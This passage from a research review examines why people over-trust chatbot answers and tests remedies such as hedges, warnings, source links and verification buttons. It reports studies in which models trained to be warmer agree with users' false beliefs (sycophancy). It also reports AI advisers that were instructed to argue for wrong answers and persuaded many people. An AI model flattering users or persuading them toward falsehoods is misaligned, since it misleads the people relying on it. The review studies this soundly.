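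Participants weren't told what kind of adviser they had. About half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. This group was about as likely to change their answers as those who thought the adviser was a person (51% versus 47%). If people deferred mainly because they believe machines are accurate, advisers mistaken for machines should have been clearly more persuasive. However, this comparison includes few people, and they guessed what their adviser was after the conversations.

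### When true answers have an advantage

Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for truth when people discussed conspiracy theories with a model, while Jones and colleagues found a limited one. Across the first and last conversations from all four experiments in which the AI disagreed with the participant, it succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 71% when arguing for the wrong one. Almost all of this difference came from participants who had been confident in their answers. Using a statistical model, Jones and colleagues estimated that truth's advantage was about one percentage point for someone 50% confident in their answer and 17 points for someone 90% confident.

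Confident people were harder to talk out of their answers, especially when they were right. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the predicted chance of talking someone out of a correct answer fell from 82% to 60%, while the chance for a wrong answer fell only from 83% to 77%. People with good reasons for their answer seem to have been able to use them in the discussion. People who liked effortful thinking were more likely to resist, but those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were not.

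Truth had no advantage when advisers gave only bare hints, so people need to hear an argument before its weaknesses can put them off. The advantage was also clearer for human advisers than for GPT-5. In the last conversation of Experiment 4, people succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. People may be worse than GPT-5 at defending a falsehood. The AI advisers also conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to argue for a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they argued for a right one. As in the conspiracy experiments, some of truth's advantage may therefore come from the model.

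In the groups without feedback, people rejected false claims more often than true ones in the early conversations, but this didn't make them more skeptical of the same adviser by the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

### How far the results fit the four explanations

The groups without feedback had little to learn from, so their results are weaker evidence against the view that reliance is reasonable than they seem. For each participant, the researchers chose two questions that the participant had confidently answered correctly and two that they had confidently answered incorrectly. An adviser that was always right agreed with the participant on the first two and disagreed on the other two, while one that was always wrong did the reverse. Both therefore agreed with half of the participant's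 confident answers, and without feedback the participant could tell a right adviser from a wrong one only by the quality of its arguments.

The questions in these experiments were unusually deceptive, and 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Outside the laboratory, people are more often right about what they are sure of, so they would probably notice if a chatbot was always wrong, because it would keep contradicting things they know. The results apply better to subjects on which users' own opinions are a poor check.

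The results with feedback show that people learn from a track record, which supports the view that reliance is reasonable. They also fit the view that fluency and confidence mislead, because people who can't check an answer have to judge it by how convincing it sounds. Conversations persuaded far more people than hints did, but a conversation contains reasons as well as an assured tone, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

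High trust in the first conversation fits the belief that machines are accurate. Compared with GPT-5, however, hints labeled as coming from an AI persuaded few people, as did human advisers mistaken for an AI. There is little support for the view that people treat a model as a person, since the record also affected reliance on hints. This doesn't refute Macrine's prediction, which is about the feeling of dealing with someone, because these experiments didn't measure that feeling.

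These results come from five short conversations in one sitting, with advisers instructed to persuade and no payment for accuracy. In other experiments, paying people for correct answers made them defer less, so participants here may have been less careful than someone making a real decision.

### Which everyday tasks give feedback

Programmers get some of the best feedback. Code that calls a nonexistent function fails within seconds, and the error message often identifies the line. A spreadsheet formula or file-renaming command with a similar mistake also fails quickly. Biswas and Lin found that the most skeptical conversations were more common in technical help than in writing, which fits this difference in feedback. But the feedback is partial, because a program can run without errors and still calculate the wrong figure or leave a security hole.

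Users have a harder time learning how reliable a model's health advice is. Many minor illnesses clear up whatever the patient does, so bad advice can seem to have worked, and the harm from a poor diet may take years to appear. Jones and colleagues make the same point about financial and career advice. An applicant who doesn't get the job can't easily tell whether the chatbot's advice was to blame, because so much else affects the outcome. Users usually get no feedback on answers about history. Someone who reads a false account of a treaty will probably never find out that it was false unless they look it up.

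Feedback in one area may also distort trust in another. If trust carries over outside the laboratory as it did in Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju's experiment, a programmer who has seen a model's code work hundreds of times will trust its medical answers more, without evidence that they are reliable. Conversely, someone who caught a chatbot inventing references in 2023 may still distrust it after several new versions have made the error rare.

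### What a long field study would have to measure

A good field study would follow people for months as they used chatbots for their own purposes. It would need records of the conversations, because people's descriptions of their habits are unreliable. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some participants who said they checked everything a model wrote also accepted its summaries uncritically. The paper recommends adding chat logs to surveys and tracking trust through repeated use and software updates.

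Researchers would also have to know which answers were right. Suppose 200 people each receive ten checkable answers a day for six months from a model that is wrong 5% of the time. Each person would see about 1,800 answers, about 90 of them wrong. Specialists couldn't check all 360,000 answers, but they could check a random 100 per person. That sample would contain about 1,000 wrong answers, or about five per person. Researchers could use it to track how well the group as a whole tells right answers from wrong ones over time, but not how well any one user does.

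Users would have to record how likely they think some answers are to be right as soon as they read them, before they could check. Later they would report whether they acted on each of these answers, and whether and how they found out if it was right. Asking for these estimates could make people more careful, so a comparison group should use the chatbot without being asked. The researchers would need to separate topics with quick feedback from those without it, and track the people who stop using the chatbot. If those who notice the worst errors leave, the remaining users will seem more trusting even though nobody's opinion has changed.

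Model updates would help test whether users learn from experience. When a new version makes fewer errors, users who learn from results should trust it more in subjects where they get feedback. Their trust should rise more slowly, if at all, in other subjects. If it rises equally in both, users are probably responding to the announcement or the new version's manner, or applying what they learned in subjects with feedback to the others.

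## Changing how the model speaks

Users seldom find out how often a chatbot is right about history or health, so they can't use its record to decide which answers to doubt. Developers could instead change the model's wording so that a confident sentence is again a sign of a correct one. They could train the model to express doubt when it is unsure, to sound less like a person, or to be less warm.

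A good change to how the model speaks lowers users' acceptance of wrong answers more than their acceptance of right ones. A change that lowers both equally only makes users more suspicious. Even a good change can do harm when the model is very accurate, if users replace the answers they doubt with guesses. If they look those answers up in a good source instead, they lose only time when they doubt a right answer.

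### From the model's uncertainty to the reader's doubt

A *hedge* is a phrase that softens a statement, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". A hedge is useful only if developers can estimate how likely the answer is to be right and express that estimate in words, and if readers understand those words as intended.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) compared ways of estimating a model's uncertainty in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. In their puzzle task, a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out from 24 similar ones. If the person asks for the pink spiral and two pieces match, the AI should be unsure. The probabilities the model gave to its own moves implied 97% confidence, but only 53% of the moves were right. Asking the model separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one worked better. The calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.15, and the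 estimates separated right moves from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.65. But similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% and barely changed the estimated uncertainty.

To choose the wording, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a dictionary of hedges, each with the range of confidence it is likely to suggest. A model then rewrites the answer with hedges that fit. The ranges came from a group of language models, and people may read the phrases differently. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) had people rate hedges instead.

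Training can also combine the two steps. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adjusts a speaker model according to how sure it sounds, whether a listener model accepts its answer and whether the answer is correct. This comes close to the test for a good change, except that the listener isn't a person. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes another method, which rewards hedges that match the model's internal confidence. Its evaluators compare how natural and helpful the hedges are but are told to ignore whether the answers are correct, so their comparisons can't show whether readers would catch more errors.

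### An early trial with medical questions

The best-known trial of hedging is now mostly of historical interest, but its design is still useful. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 Americans answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

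In one group, half of the AI answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A third group saw answers without hedges, and a fourth saw no AI answers. Participants in all four groups could search the web.

The researchers chose at random which answers had a hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than others. The table shows how many answers participants accepted, which can be calculated from their accuracy because each question had only two possible answers.

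| Type of hedge | Wrong answers accepted without hedge | Wrong answers accepted with hedge | Right answers accepted without hedge | Right answers accepted with hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 56% | 48% | 92% | 89% |
| Impersonal | 67% | 52% | 95% | 83% |

First-person hedges lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points and of right answers by about 3. Impersonal hedges lowered acceptance by about 15 and 12 points. Both pass the test, which is surprising because the hedges were unrelated to accuracy. The most likely reason is that they made people check. Participants said they had done their own web search for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without one. People who search can catch an error even if the hedge that prompted them was arbitrary. But the comparison of right and wrong answers was exploratory and used four questions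 of each kind, so the difference between the two types of hedge may be noise.

The benefit also depended on how often the search engine was wrong. At the rates in the table, random first-person hedges improve users' accuracy only if the system is wrong more than about 26% of the time, and impersonal ones only if it is wrong more than about 43% of the time. Current chatbots are wrong less often than that on many subjects, where hedging their answers at random would make users less accurate. Even in the experiment, people who saw first-person hedges got 73% of the questions right, which was better than the 64% scored by people who saw no hedges but no better than the 74% scored by people who had no AI.

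### Hedges placed on the errors

Poelitz and colleagues tested the effect of hedging only the AI's errors. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges from the puzzle and asked how they would respond to the AI's latest message. Participants who saw only the AI's usual messages accepted 78% of its wrong moves and couldn't tell them from right ones. For another group, the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message and a hedge only to messages with wrong moves. This group accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones.

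That is a large and selective improvement, although the descriptions account for part of it, and even with perfectly placed hedges people accepted more than a third of the wrong moves. Models can't match that placement for now, because it relied on the researchers knowing which moves were wrong. When Poelitz and colleagues placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors with an AUC of only about 0.55, participants responded to the hedges but didn't make better decisions. Hedging can therefore work, but only as well as the uncertainty estimate identifies errors.

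The hedges that models write without special training are also poorly placed. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 questions to five models with downloadable weights, once in full and once with a key detail missing. A question about Geronimo's people became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the full questions. A careful person would say which chief they had in mind, but the models stated an assumption or mentioned the missing detail in only 6% of their answers. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% to full ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

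Across both versions of the questions, 64% of these hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of the others. But the models hedged only 25% of their wrong answers, so a reader who rejected every hedged answer would still accept three-quarters of the errors. The models also hedged 11% of their right answers. If a model that is right 95% of the time hedged at the same rates, 1,000 answers would contain about 12 hedged errors and 105 hedged right answers. Looking up all 117 might be worthwhile for medical questions, but replacing them with guesses would not. Stronger models may hedge better, since Sadi and colleagues used the lowest available reasoning settings and asked for concise answers.

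### Numbers and marks on single words

Replacing vague phrases with precise numbers may not help readers, because a model's stated confidence is often high whatever the quality of its answer. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier research in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Such numbers can also make readers overconfident. In an experiment with 1,364 people, reported in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), participants who saw a model's answer and its stated confidence became substantially more confident in their own answers.

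Marking the uncertain parts of an answer has also had mixed results. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing uncertainty for individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often, and concluded that such marks can raise acceptance without helping users detect errors. Perhaps marking a few words makes the unmarked ones look safe. Showing uncertainty about the relations between parts of an answer made people search the web and click links less often, whereas first-person hedges were associated with more searching in Kim and colleagues' trial. If hedges help mainly by getting people to check, most of that benefit is lost when people use the display instead of checking.

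### What human hedging has that model hedging lacks

Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should imitate some features of human hedging, an approach they call *anthropomimetic uncertainty*. One of these features is consistency. People differ in what they mean by "probably", but each person tends to use the word in much the same way over time, so coworkers can learn what that person means by it.

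Models hedge much less consistently. Ulmer and colleagues had six commercial models answer the same 250 trivia questions in various roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. As citizens before a monarch, the models almost always expressed uncertainty, while in a neutral setting most used few hedges or only one kind. How well the hedges matched accuracy also varied greatly between roles. A user therefore can't learn what a model's "probably" means in one conversation and rely on that meaning in the next.

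Human speakers also adapt their hedges to what the listener knows, and can usually explain a doubt. "I'm not sure, because the two reports give different dates" is more useful than "I'm not sure", because the listener can check the dates. Models can write such explanations, but nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether the stated reason is the real source of the uncertainty. People also risk their credibility when they sound certain, so they have a reason to hedge when they are unsure.

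Human hedging is worth copying for its steady link between a phrase and a level of confidence, but not for its tact. People also hedge to be polite, especially to a boss or a teacher, and listeners allow for this. For example, they take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it refers to deafness than to insomnia, apparently because they expect speakers to soften bad news. A reader who makes the same allowance for a chatbot will misread a hedge that came from a probability estimate.

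### Readers who discount hedges and users who dislike them

Even if a model hedged consistently, readers would understand its hedges differently. In research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used or understood "possible" to mean a probability anywhere from 17% to 89%. People do respond strongly to clear differences in wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The effect of more similar phrases is harder to predict. Participants relied on "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time and "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, although most English speakers would struggle to say how the two differ.

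Hedges can also be less effective in one language than in another. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* had bilingual people read the opening of a model's answer to a trivia question, such as "I think it's", and decide whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than in English. This makes sense because Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so a hedge is weaker evidence of doubt. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese. When the researchers asked it to include an expression of certainty or doubt, 59% of its choices in Japanese were weak. The additional hedges therefore did little to protect Japanese readers from overreliance.

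Many users also prefer a chatbot that sounds sure. First-person hedges reduced errors most in Kim and colleagues' trial, but participants who saw them were less willing to use the system in future than those who saw none (2.9 against 3.3 on a five-point scale). Companies therefore have a commercial reason not to add such hedges. Ulmer and colleagues also cite evidence that reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score a chatbot's answers, can give hedged answers negative scores. If so, ordinary training would remove even well-placed hedges.

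Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, part of a design guide, presents first-person hedges as a way to reduce overreliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them with their users. Because the effect of hedges depends heavily on where they are placed, these tests should measure how many right answers users reject as well as how many wrong ones they accept.

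### Making the wording less humanlike

If people trust chatbots partly because they sound human, developers could make them sound less so. They first need a way to measure how humanlike a text is, which Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) provide in *HUMT DUMT*. Their measure, HumT, uses an early language model, GPT-2, to compare the probability of a text following "He said" or "She said" with its probability following "It said":

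HumT = log [(P("He said" + text) + P("She said" + text)) ÷ P("It said" + text)]

A higher score means a more humanlike tone. "Hello!" scores above zero because people say it far more often than things do, while a line of code scores below zero. High-scoring answers tend to contain "I" and other personal pronouns, and low-scoring ones have longer words and a more analytical style. The scores correlate strongly with a measure of how socially close the speaker seems (0.87) and less strongly with a measure of warmth (0.45).

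Cheng and colleagues applied HumT to five large collections of paired answers in which users or raters had chosen the better of the two. In all five, the preferred answers were slightly less humanlike, by 1% to 4%. The main exception was greetings, where people seemed to like a humanlike tone. The answers also differed in other ways. For example, one rejected answer came from a model that claimed to be 30 years old, and users may have disliked the falsehood more than the tone.

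The researchers then used these choices to change a model. Their method, DumT, trains the model on 500 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was the less humanlike one, making that answer more probable relative to the other. The resulting model dropped openings such as "A great choice!" and scored slightly higher than the original on a standard set of tests. When people compared the two models' answers to 500 prompts, they preferred DumT's for 40% and the original's for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some liked DumT's answers for giving more information in fewer words, and others objected to the original model pretending to be sorry.

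Cheng and colleagues therefore give good reason to think that developers can remove humanlike phrases without annoying most users. They didn't measure whether doing so leads readers to accept fewer wrong answers, and earlier findings are mixed. The enthusiastic chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* seemed to make people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Removing its enthusiasm might reduce overreliance and increase underreliance by similar amounts, which would fail the test for a good change. Denser answers could even increase overreliance, since readers tend to take detail as a sign of knowledge.

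This remedy can also conflict with hedging. *HUMT DUMT* gives "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" as an example of a more humanlike tone than "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe". In one of its example training pairs, the rejected answer asks the user for more context and admits it doesn't fully understand the request. Training on many such pairs could remove useful hedges and questions along with the pleasantries. Developers could avoid this by leaving out pairs where the more humanlike answer expresses doubt.

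### Warmth and accuracy

Warmth may affect how accurate a model is as well as how readers respond to it. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), an Oxford study published in Nature, found that models trained to be warmer made more mistakes. The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

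The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's headline range of 10 to 30 points is well above these averages. The size of the increase also depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
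|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Agreeing with a user's false belief is a form of *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down writes that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees. The Oxford Internet Institute's page about the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives a subtler example. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models reply that this is a hoax, while a warmer one might call coughing an interesting response.

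Several checks suggest that the warmth caused the errors. When the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept their scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests, except for the smallest one, so the training hadn't simply made them less capable. They wrote shorter answers, but controlling for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Telling an ordinary model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

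The cause may be that people often soften the truth in writing to be kind, so a model trained on kind replies may also learn to avoid contradicting people. If so, training on replies that are both warm and frank, such as a good therapist's, might help. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. They also note that companies may use more sophisticated training than theirs, so the size of the effect in commercial chatbots is uncertain.

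If the effect carries over, a friendly tone becomes a weak sign of lower accuracy. Suppose a user gets half of their answers from a neutral model that is wrong 15% of the time and half from a warm one that is wrong 22% of the time. Preferring the neutral answers would separate right from wrong with an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Readers can therefore use warmth to choose between chatbots, but not to choose which of the warm one's answers to check, because its right answers are just as friendly as its wrong ones.

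Developers have a reason to make models less warm even if readers get no better at spotting errors. If readers accept 60% of wrong answers from either model, they accept about 13 errors per 100 answers from the warm model and 9 per 100 from the neutral one. The neutral model gives them fewer wrong answers without losing any right ones.

### Whether "I'm not sure" suggests a mind

First-person hedges may solve an old problem but create a new one, because a program that writes "I'm not sure" sounds as if it had examined its own thoughts. "I might be wrong" is also among the cues that can make a model seem conscious. Some methods encourage this impression. For example, one of the hedging prompts in *MetaFaith* (2025) gives the assistant "a shy and bashful personality". A reader could easily mistake that assistant's probability estimate for modesty.

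Kim and colleagues found no sign that first-person hedges make a system seem more humanlike. Participants rated the search engine about equally humanlike whether it used first-person hedges (3.0 out of 5), impersonal ones (3.1) or none (3.1). A questionnaire after eight answers could miss a social habit that people don't notice in themselves, or an impression that builds up over months. But even if first-person hedges did make chatbots seem more humanlike, people might not accept more errors. People who attributed more feelings to ChatGPT didn't follow its advice more often, and the hedges themselves give people a reason to doubt the answers.

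Impersonal wording can also mislead readers about the source of the uncertainty. "It's not clear" suggests that experts disagree, when the facts may be settled and only the model is unsure. Readers in the trial seem to have taken it that way. Among those who saw impersonal hedges, 52% thought the system had found conflicting or unreliable information or that the question was hard, and only 7% mentioned the system's own limitations. With first-person hedges, the figures were 41% and 21%. A patient who wrongly concludes that medicine has no answer may stop looking instead of asking a doctor.

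Developers could avoid both problems with a sentence such as "This system often gets questions like this wrong", which attributes the uncertainty to the program without using "I". The choice between "I" and "the system" had no consistent effect on trust in Cohn and colleagues' experiments, but the answers they tested expressed no doubt. Until someone tests such a sentence against a first-person hedge, the risk of suggesting that the model has a mind is a reason to avoid giving it a shy personality, but not to remove "I'm not sure" from answers that are likely to be wrong.

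## Changing the interface and preparing the user

Hedges work only as well as the estimate of when the model is wrong, and that estimate is still poor. Companies can also keep the wording and add features around it, such as a warning, links to sources or a button for checking facts. Companies or others can prepare people before they use a chatbot. Some of these measures take a second to read, while others slow down every answer.

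A label that appears on every answer can't show which ones are wrong because, like the polish in the worked example, it is equally common on right and wrong answers. It can help users tell them apart only if it gets users to read an answer more closely or check it elsewhere. Otherwise it only makes them more suspicious of every answer.

### Notices that identify an AI

The easiest measure is to tell users they are dealing with an AI, and some laws now require this. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Under the Act's timetable, the requirement took effect on August 2, 2026. A California law from 2019 forbids using a disguised bot to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote. Since November 2025, New York has required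 companion chatbots to remind users, at least every three hours in a long conversation, that they aren't talking to a human.

These laws stop people from mistaking a program for a person. Someone who opens ChatGPT to ask about a medicine already knows it is an AI, but a notice saying so could still remind them of their beliefs about machines and so affect how much they trust the answer.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested whether presenting text as AI-generated changes how people respond to it. A sample of 4,927 people, representative of American adults, read answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines. Google's AI had written all the answers, but some participants were shown them as AI search results and others as ordinary ones. People trusted the same text less, and were less willing to share it, when they thought it came from an AI.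 The sharing result is more secure, because the trust result held up less well in one of the statistical checks.

A German experiment with 1,059 people found a similar preference for human sources. Participants read an accurate answer about nanoparticles in sunscreen, which came from either a chatbot or a human scientist. On seven-point scales, they rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 against 5.11) and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 against 4.96). They also thought the scientist was more objective, the opposite of what the positive machine heuristic would predict. Since the answer was accurate, any doubts they had because it came from a chatbot were misplaced.

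Lower ratings don't necessarily mean that a false answer has less influence. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, in which a misleading AI-written article affected people's reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. A disclaimer didn't reduce its influence. There are good reasons to tell people when they are talking to an AI, but there is little evidence that this helps them judge which answers to believe.

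### Disclaimers and warnings

Chatbots commonly display a warning that they can make mistakes. The German team behind the sunscreen experiment had earlier tested a more pointed disclaimer with 508 people. Half read that the origin of the chatbot's data was unknown and that its quality might be poor. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its answer. More than half of the participants failed a check on whether they remembered the information about the data, but excluding them didn't change the result. The answer was accurate, so the disclaimer did no harm, but the experiment can't show whether it would have helped people judge an incorrect answer.

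Another experiment, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), did find a useful effect. In it, 419 Americans rated the accuracy of 18 answers from GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. Six answers were genuine, six contained a subtle falsehood and six an obvious one. For half of the participants, every answer carried a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

| Answer | Rated accuracy without warning (1 to 5) | Rated accuracy with warning (1 to 5) |
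|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obviously false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers and left those of genuine ones unchanged, as a good remedy should. Every answer carried the same warning, so people must have told them apart by paying more attention to the content. This helps when the content looks suspicious, as in one obviously false answer that described the sun's color in space as a closely guarded secret and then said it was neon green. Current chatbots seldom make errors like that, and close reading won't reveal that a voter registration deadline is a week too late. The effect was also small. Even with the warning, people rated subtly false answers slightly above the middle of the scale.

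Standard disclaimers may not prompt people to check AI answers, which would limit their use against errors that look plausible. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues asked 1,417 people in Germany which AI answers about the 2024 European elections they would verify. Neither disclaimers nor cited sources made people more likely to choose an answer for checking, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. People mostly chose to verify what they already doubted. These were choices in an experiment rather than real searches, but they suggest that a standard warning doesn't create the doubt that leads people to check. Any effect it has may also fade because users see the same line every day, as *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) acknowledges about its own disclaimer.

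Other labels can affect trust without giving any information about accuracy. Li and Aral labeled some AI answers with the percentage of users who had supposedly found them helpful, but picked the figures at random. People trusted an answer less when the figure was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%. Highlighting where the AI was more or less certain also lowered trust, even when some of the highlighting indicated high certainty.

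### Links to sources

A link gives users something to check an answer against. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Depending on the question, Theta's answer included an explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither.

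The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. For the AUC, agreeing with Theta counts as high credence and disagreeing as low.

| Theta's answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.45 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.48 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.53 |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.52 |

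An explanation made people more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike. Links alone raised acceptance of right answers by about six percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten, so they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, though still only slightly better than chance. The AUCs were low partly because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had got right, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already thought.

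The best design depends on how often the model is right. In the experiment, participants answered 52.6% of questions correctly with links alone and 51.5% with links and an explanation. If people accepted right answers and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, but the model was right 95% of the time, they would score about 71% with links alone and 77% with both. The two designs would do equally well with a model that was right about 57% of the time. Explanations make people less likely to reject right answers, so they could help users of an accurate model even though they look harmful in an experiment where the model is often wrong. Users of an accurate model would do better still by accepting every answer.

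Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. So people who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The test was also favorable, since the links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. The sources cited in practice can be much worse, as Oumi found when it checked Google's AI summaries.

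Links also make an answer look well supported to people who don't open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers had no citations, one or five. Some citations led to relevant pages, and others were taken at random from earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones, but people checked the citations for fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, even though they only had to hover over a number to see the web address. When people checked random citations, they rated their trust in the answers at 7.55 out of 10 on average, about the same as for answers with no citations (7.73).

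Li and Aral found an even weaker response to quality. Citations raised trust in AI search results by about as much when they were broken, invalid or invented as when they were sound. Unlike the other additions Li and Aral tested, citations led people to click more and spend longer on the results. Some people were therefore looking more closely, but apparently not enough to reduce trust in the answers with bad citations.

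A link to a source helps users who open it and check the answer against the page, but it also makes users who only notice the link more confident in an answer they haven't checked. The overall effect depends on how many users do each, and a company can't improve it just by adding more links. It might help to display the source sentence that supports each claim, so that users can compare the two without opening the link.

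### Answers that contradict themselves

Readers can detect some errors from the answer itself. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of them there. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so in this experiment people could have rejected every answer with a contradictory explanation without rejecting a right one.

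Three explanations are too few to show how good the rule is in general, and the answers to those questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. Chen and colleagues tested contradictions more systematically in their second study of videos about language models. They used the same kind of questions but wrote contradictory explanations for right answers as well as wrong ones. Participants agreed with 85% of consistent answers and 62% of contradictory ones, so people do respond to contradictions. Here, that didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, because half of the contradictory answers were right.

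An interface that highlighted contradictions could help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones if contradictions in real answers mostly accompany errors, as they did in Kim and colleagues' materials. Developers would have to measure this for each model, and the benefit will shrink as models write more consistent text. People also need to notice and understand the contradiction. Comparing two population figures is easy, but only a lawyer may see that two clauses of a contract conflict.

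### A button for checking the facts

A verification tool makes checking easier by letting users do it where they read the answer. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested several versions of such a tool and varied how conversational the chatbot was. Their 477 participants believed they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each chose one question from a list, and the assistant always gave false information. One answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

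The assistant used either a highly conversational style or a less conversational one. The researchers combined each style with one of four interfaces:

- no way to verify the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that participants could click to check the answer
- a button that they had to click before they could continue

Participants who received the more conversational answers found them more credible, although the information was false. According to the journal version of the study, the conversational style worked by suppressing the negative machine heuristic. In an earlier conference version, Liao and Sundar attributed the higher trust to social presence, the feeling that someone is there. The first explanation involves beliefs about machines, and the second is closer to the view that people treat a chatbot as a person. The experiment provides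 stronger evidence that the conversational style had an effect than it does for either explanation.

The warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fits the other evidence on disclaimers. Trust fell only among participants who clicked a verification button. Nearly half of participants checked the assistant's answer when they had the option. In the experiments on links and citations, about four in ten people given sources checked at least one, but they did so for only about a quarter of the answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment and a tenth in Ding and colleagues'. A button beside a single surprising health claim may be harder to ignore than a row of links, and participants who believed they were testing a product may have felt they should try every feature.

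Comparing people who clicked the button with people who didn't can exaggerate the tool's effect, because those who clicked may have been more skeptical to begin with. Suppose half the users already doubt the answer and rate its credibility at 3 out of 7, while the rest rate it at 5. If only the doubters click and the tool changes nobody's mind, the people who clicked will still give ratings two points lower than the people who didn't.

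This is a real possibility, because in both Knor and colleagues' experiment and the one with the warm chatbot, people with doubts were also more likely to check.

Random assignment solves the problem if researchers compare whole groups, including the people who ignored the button. In the example, people without a button would also have an average rating of 4, so the comparison would correctly show no effect. Now suppose the button does work and the group that has it averages 3.6, with half of the group clicking. If the button affects only people who click it, the effect on them is

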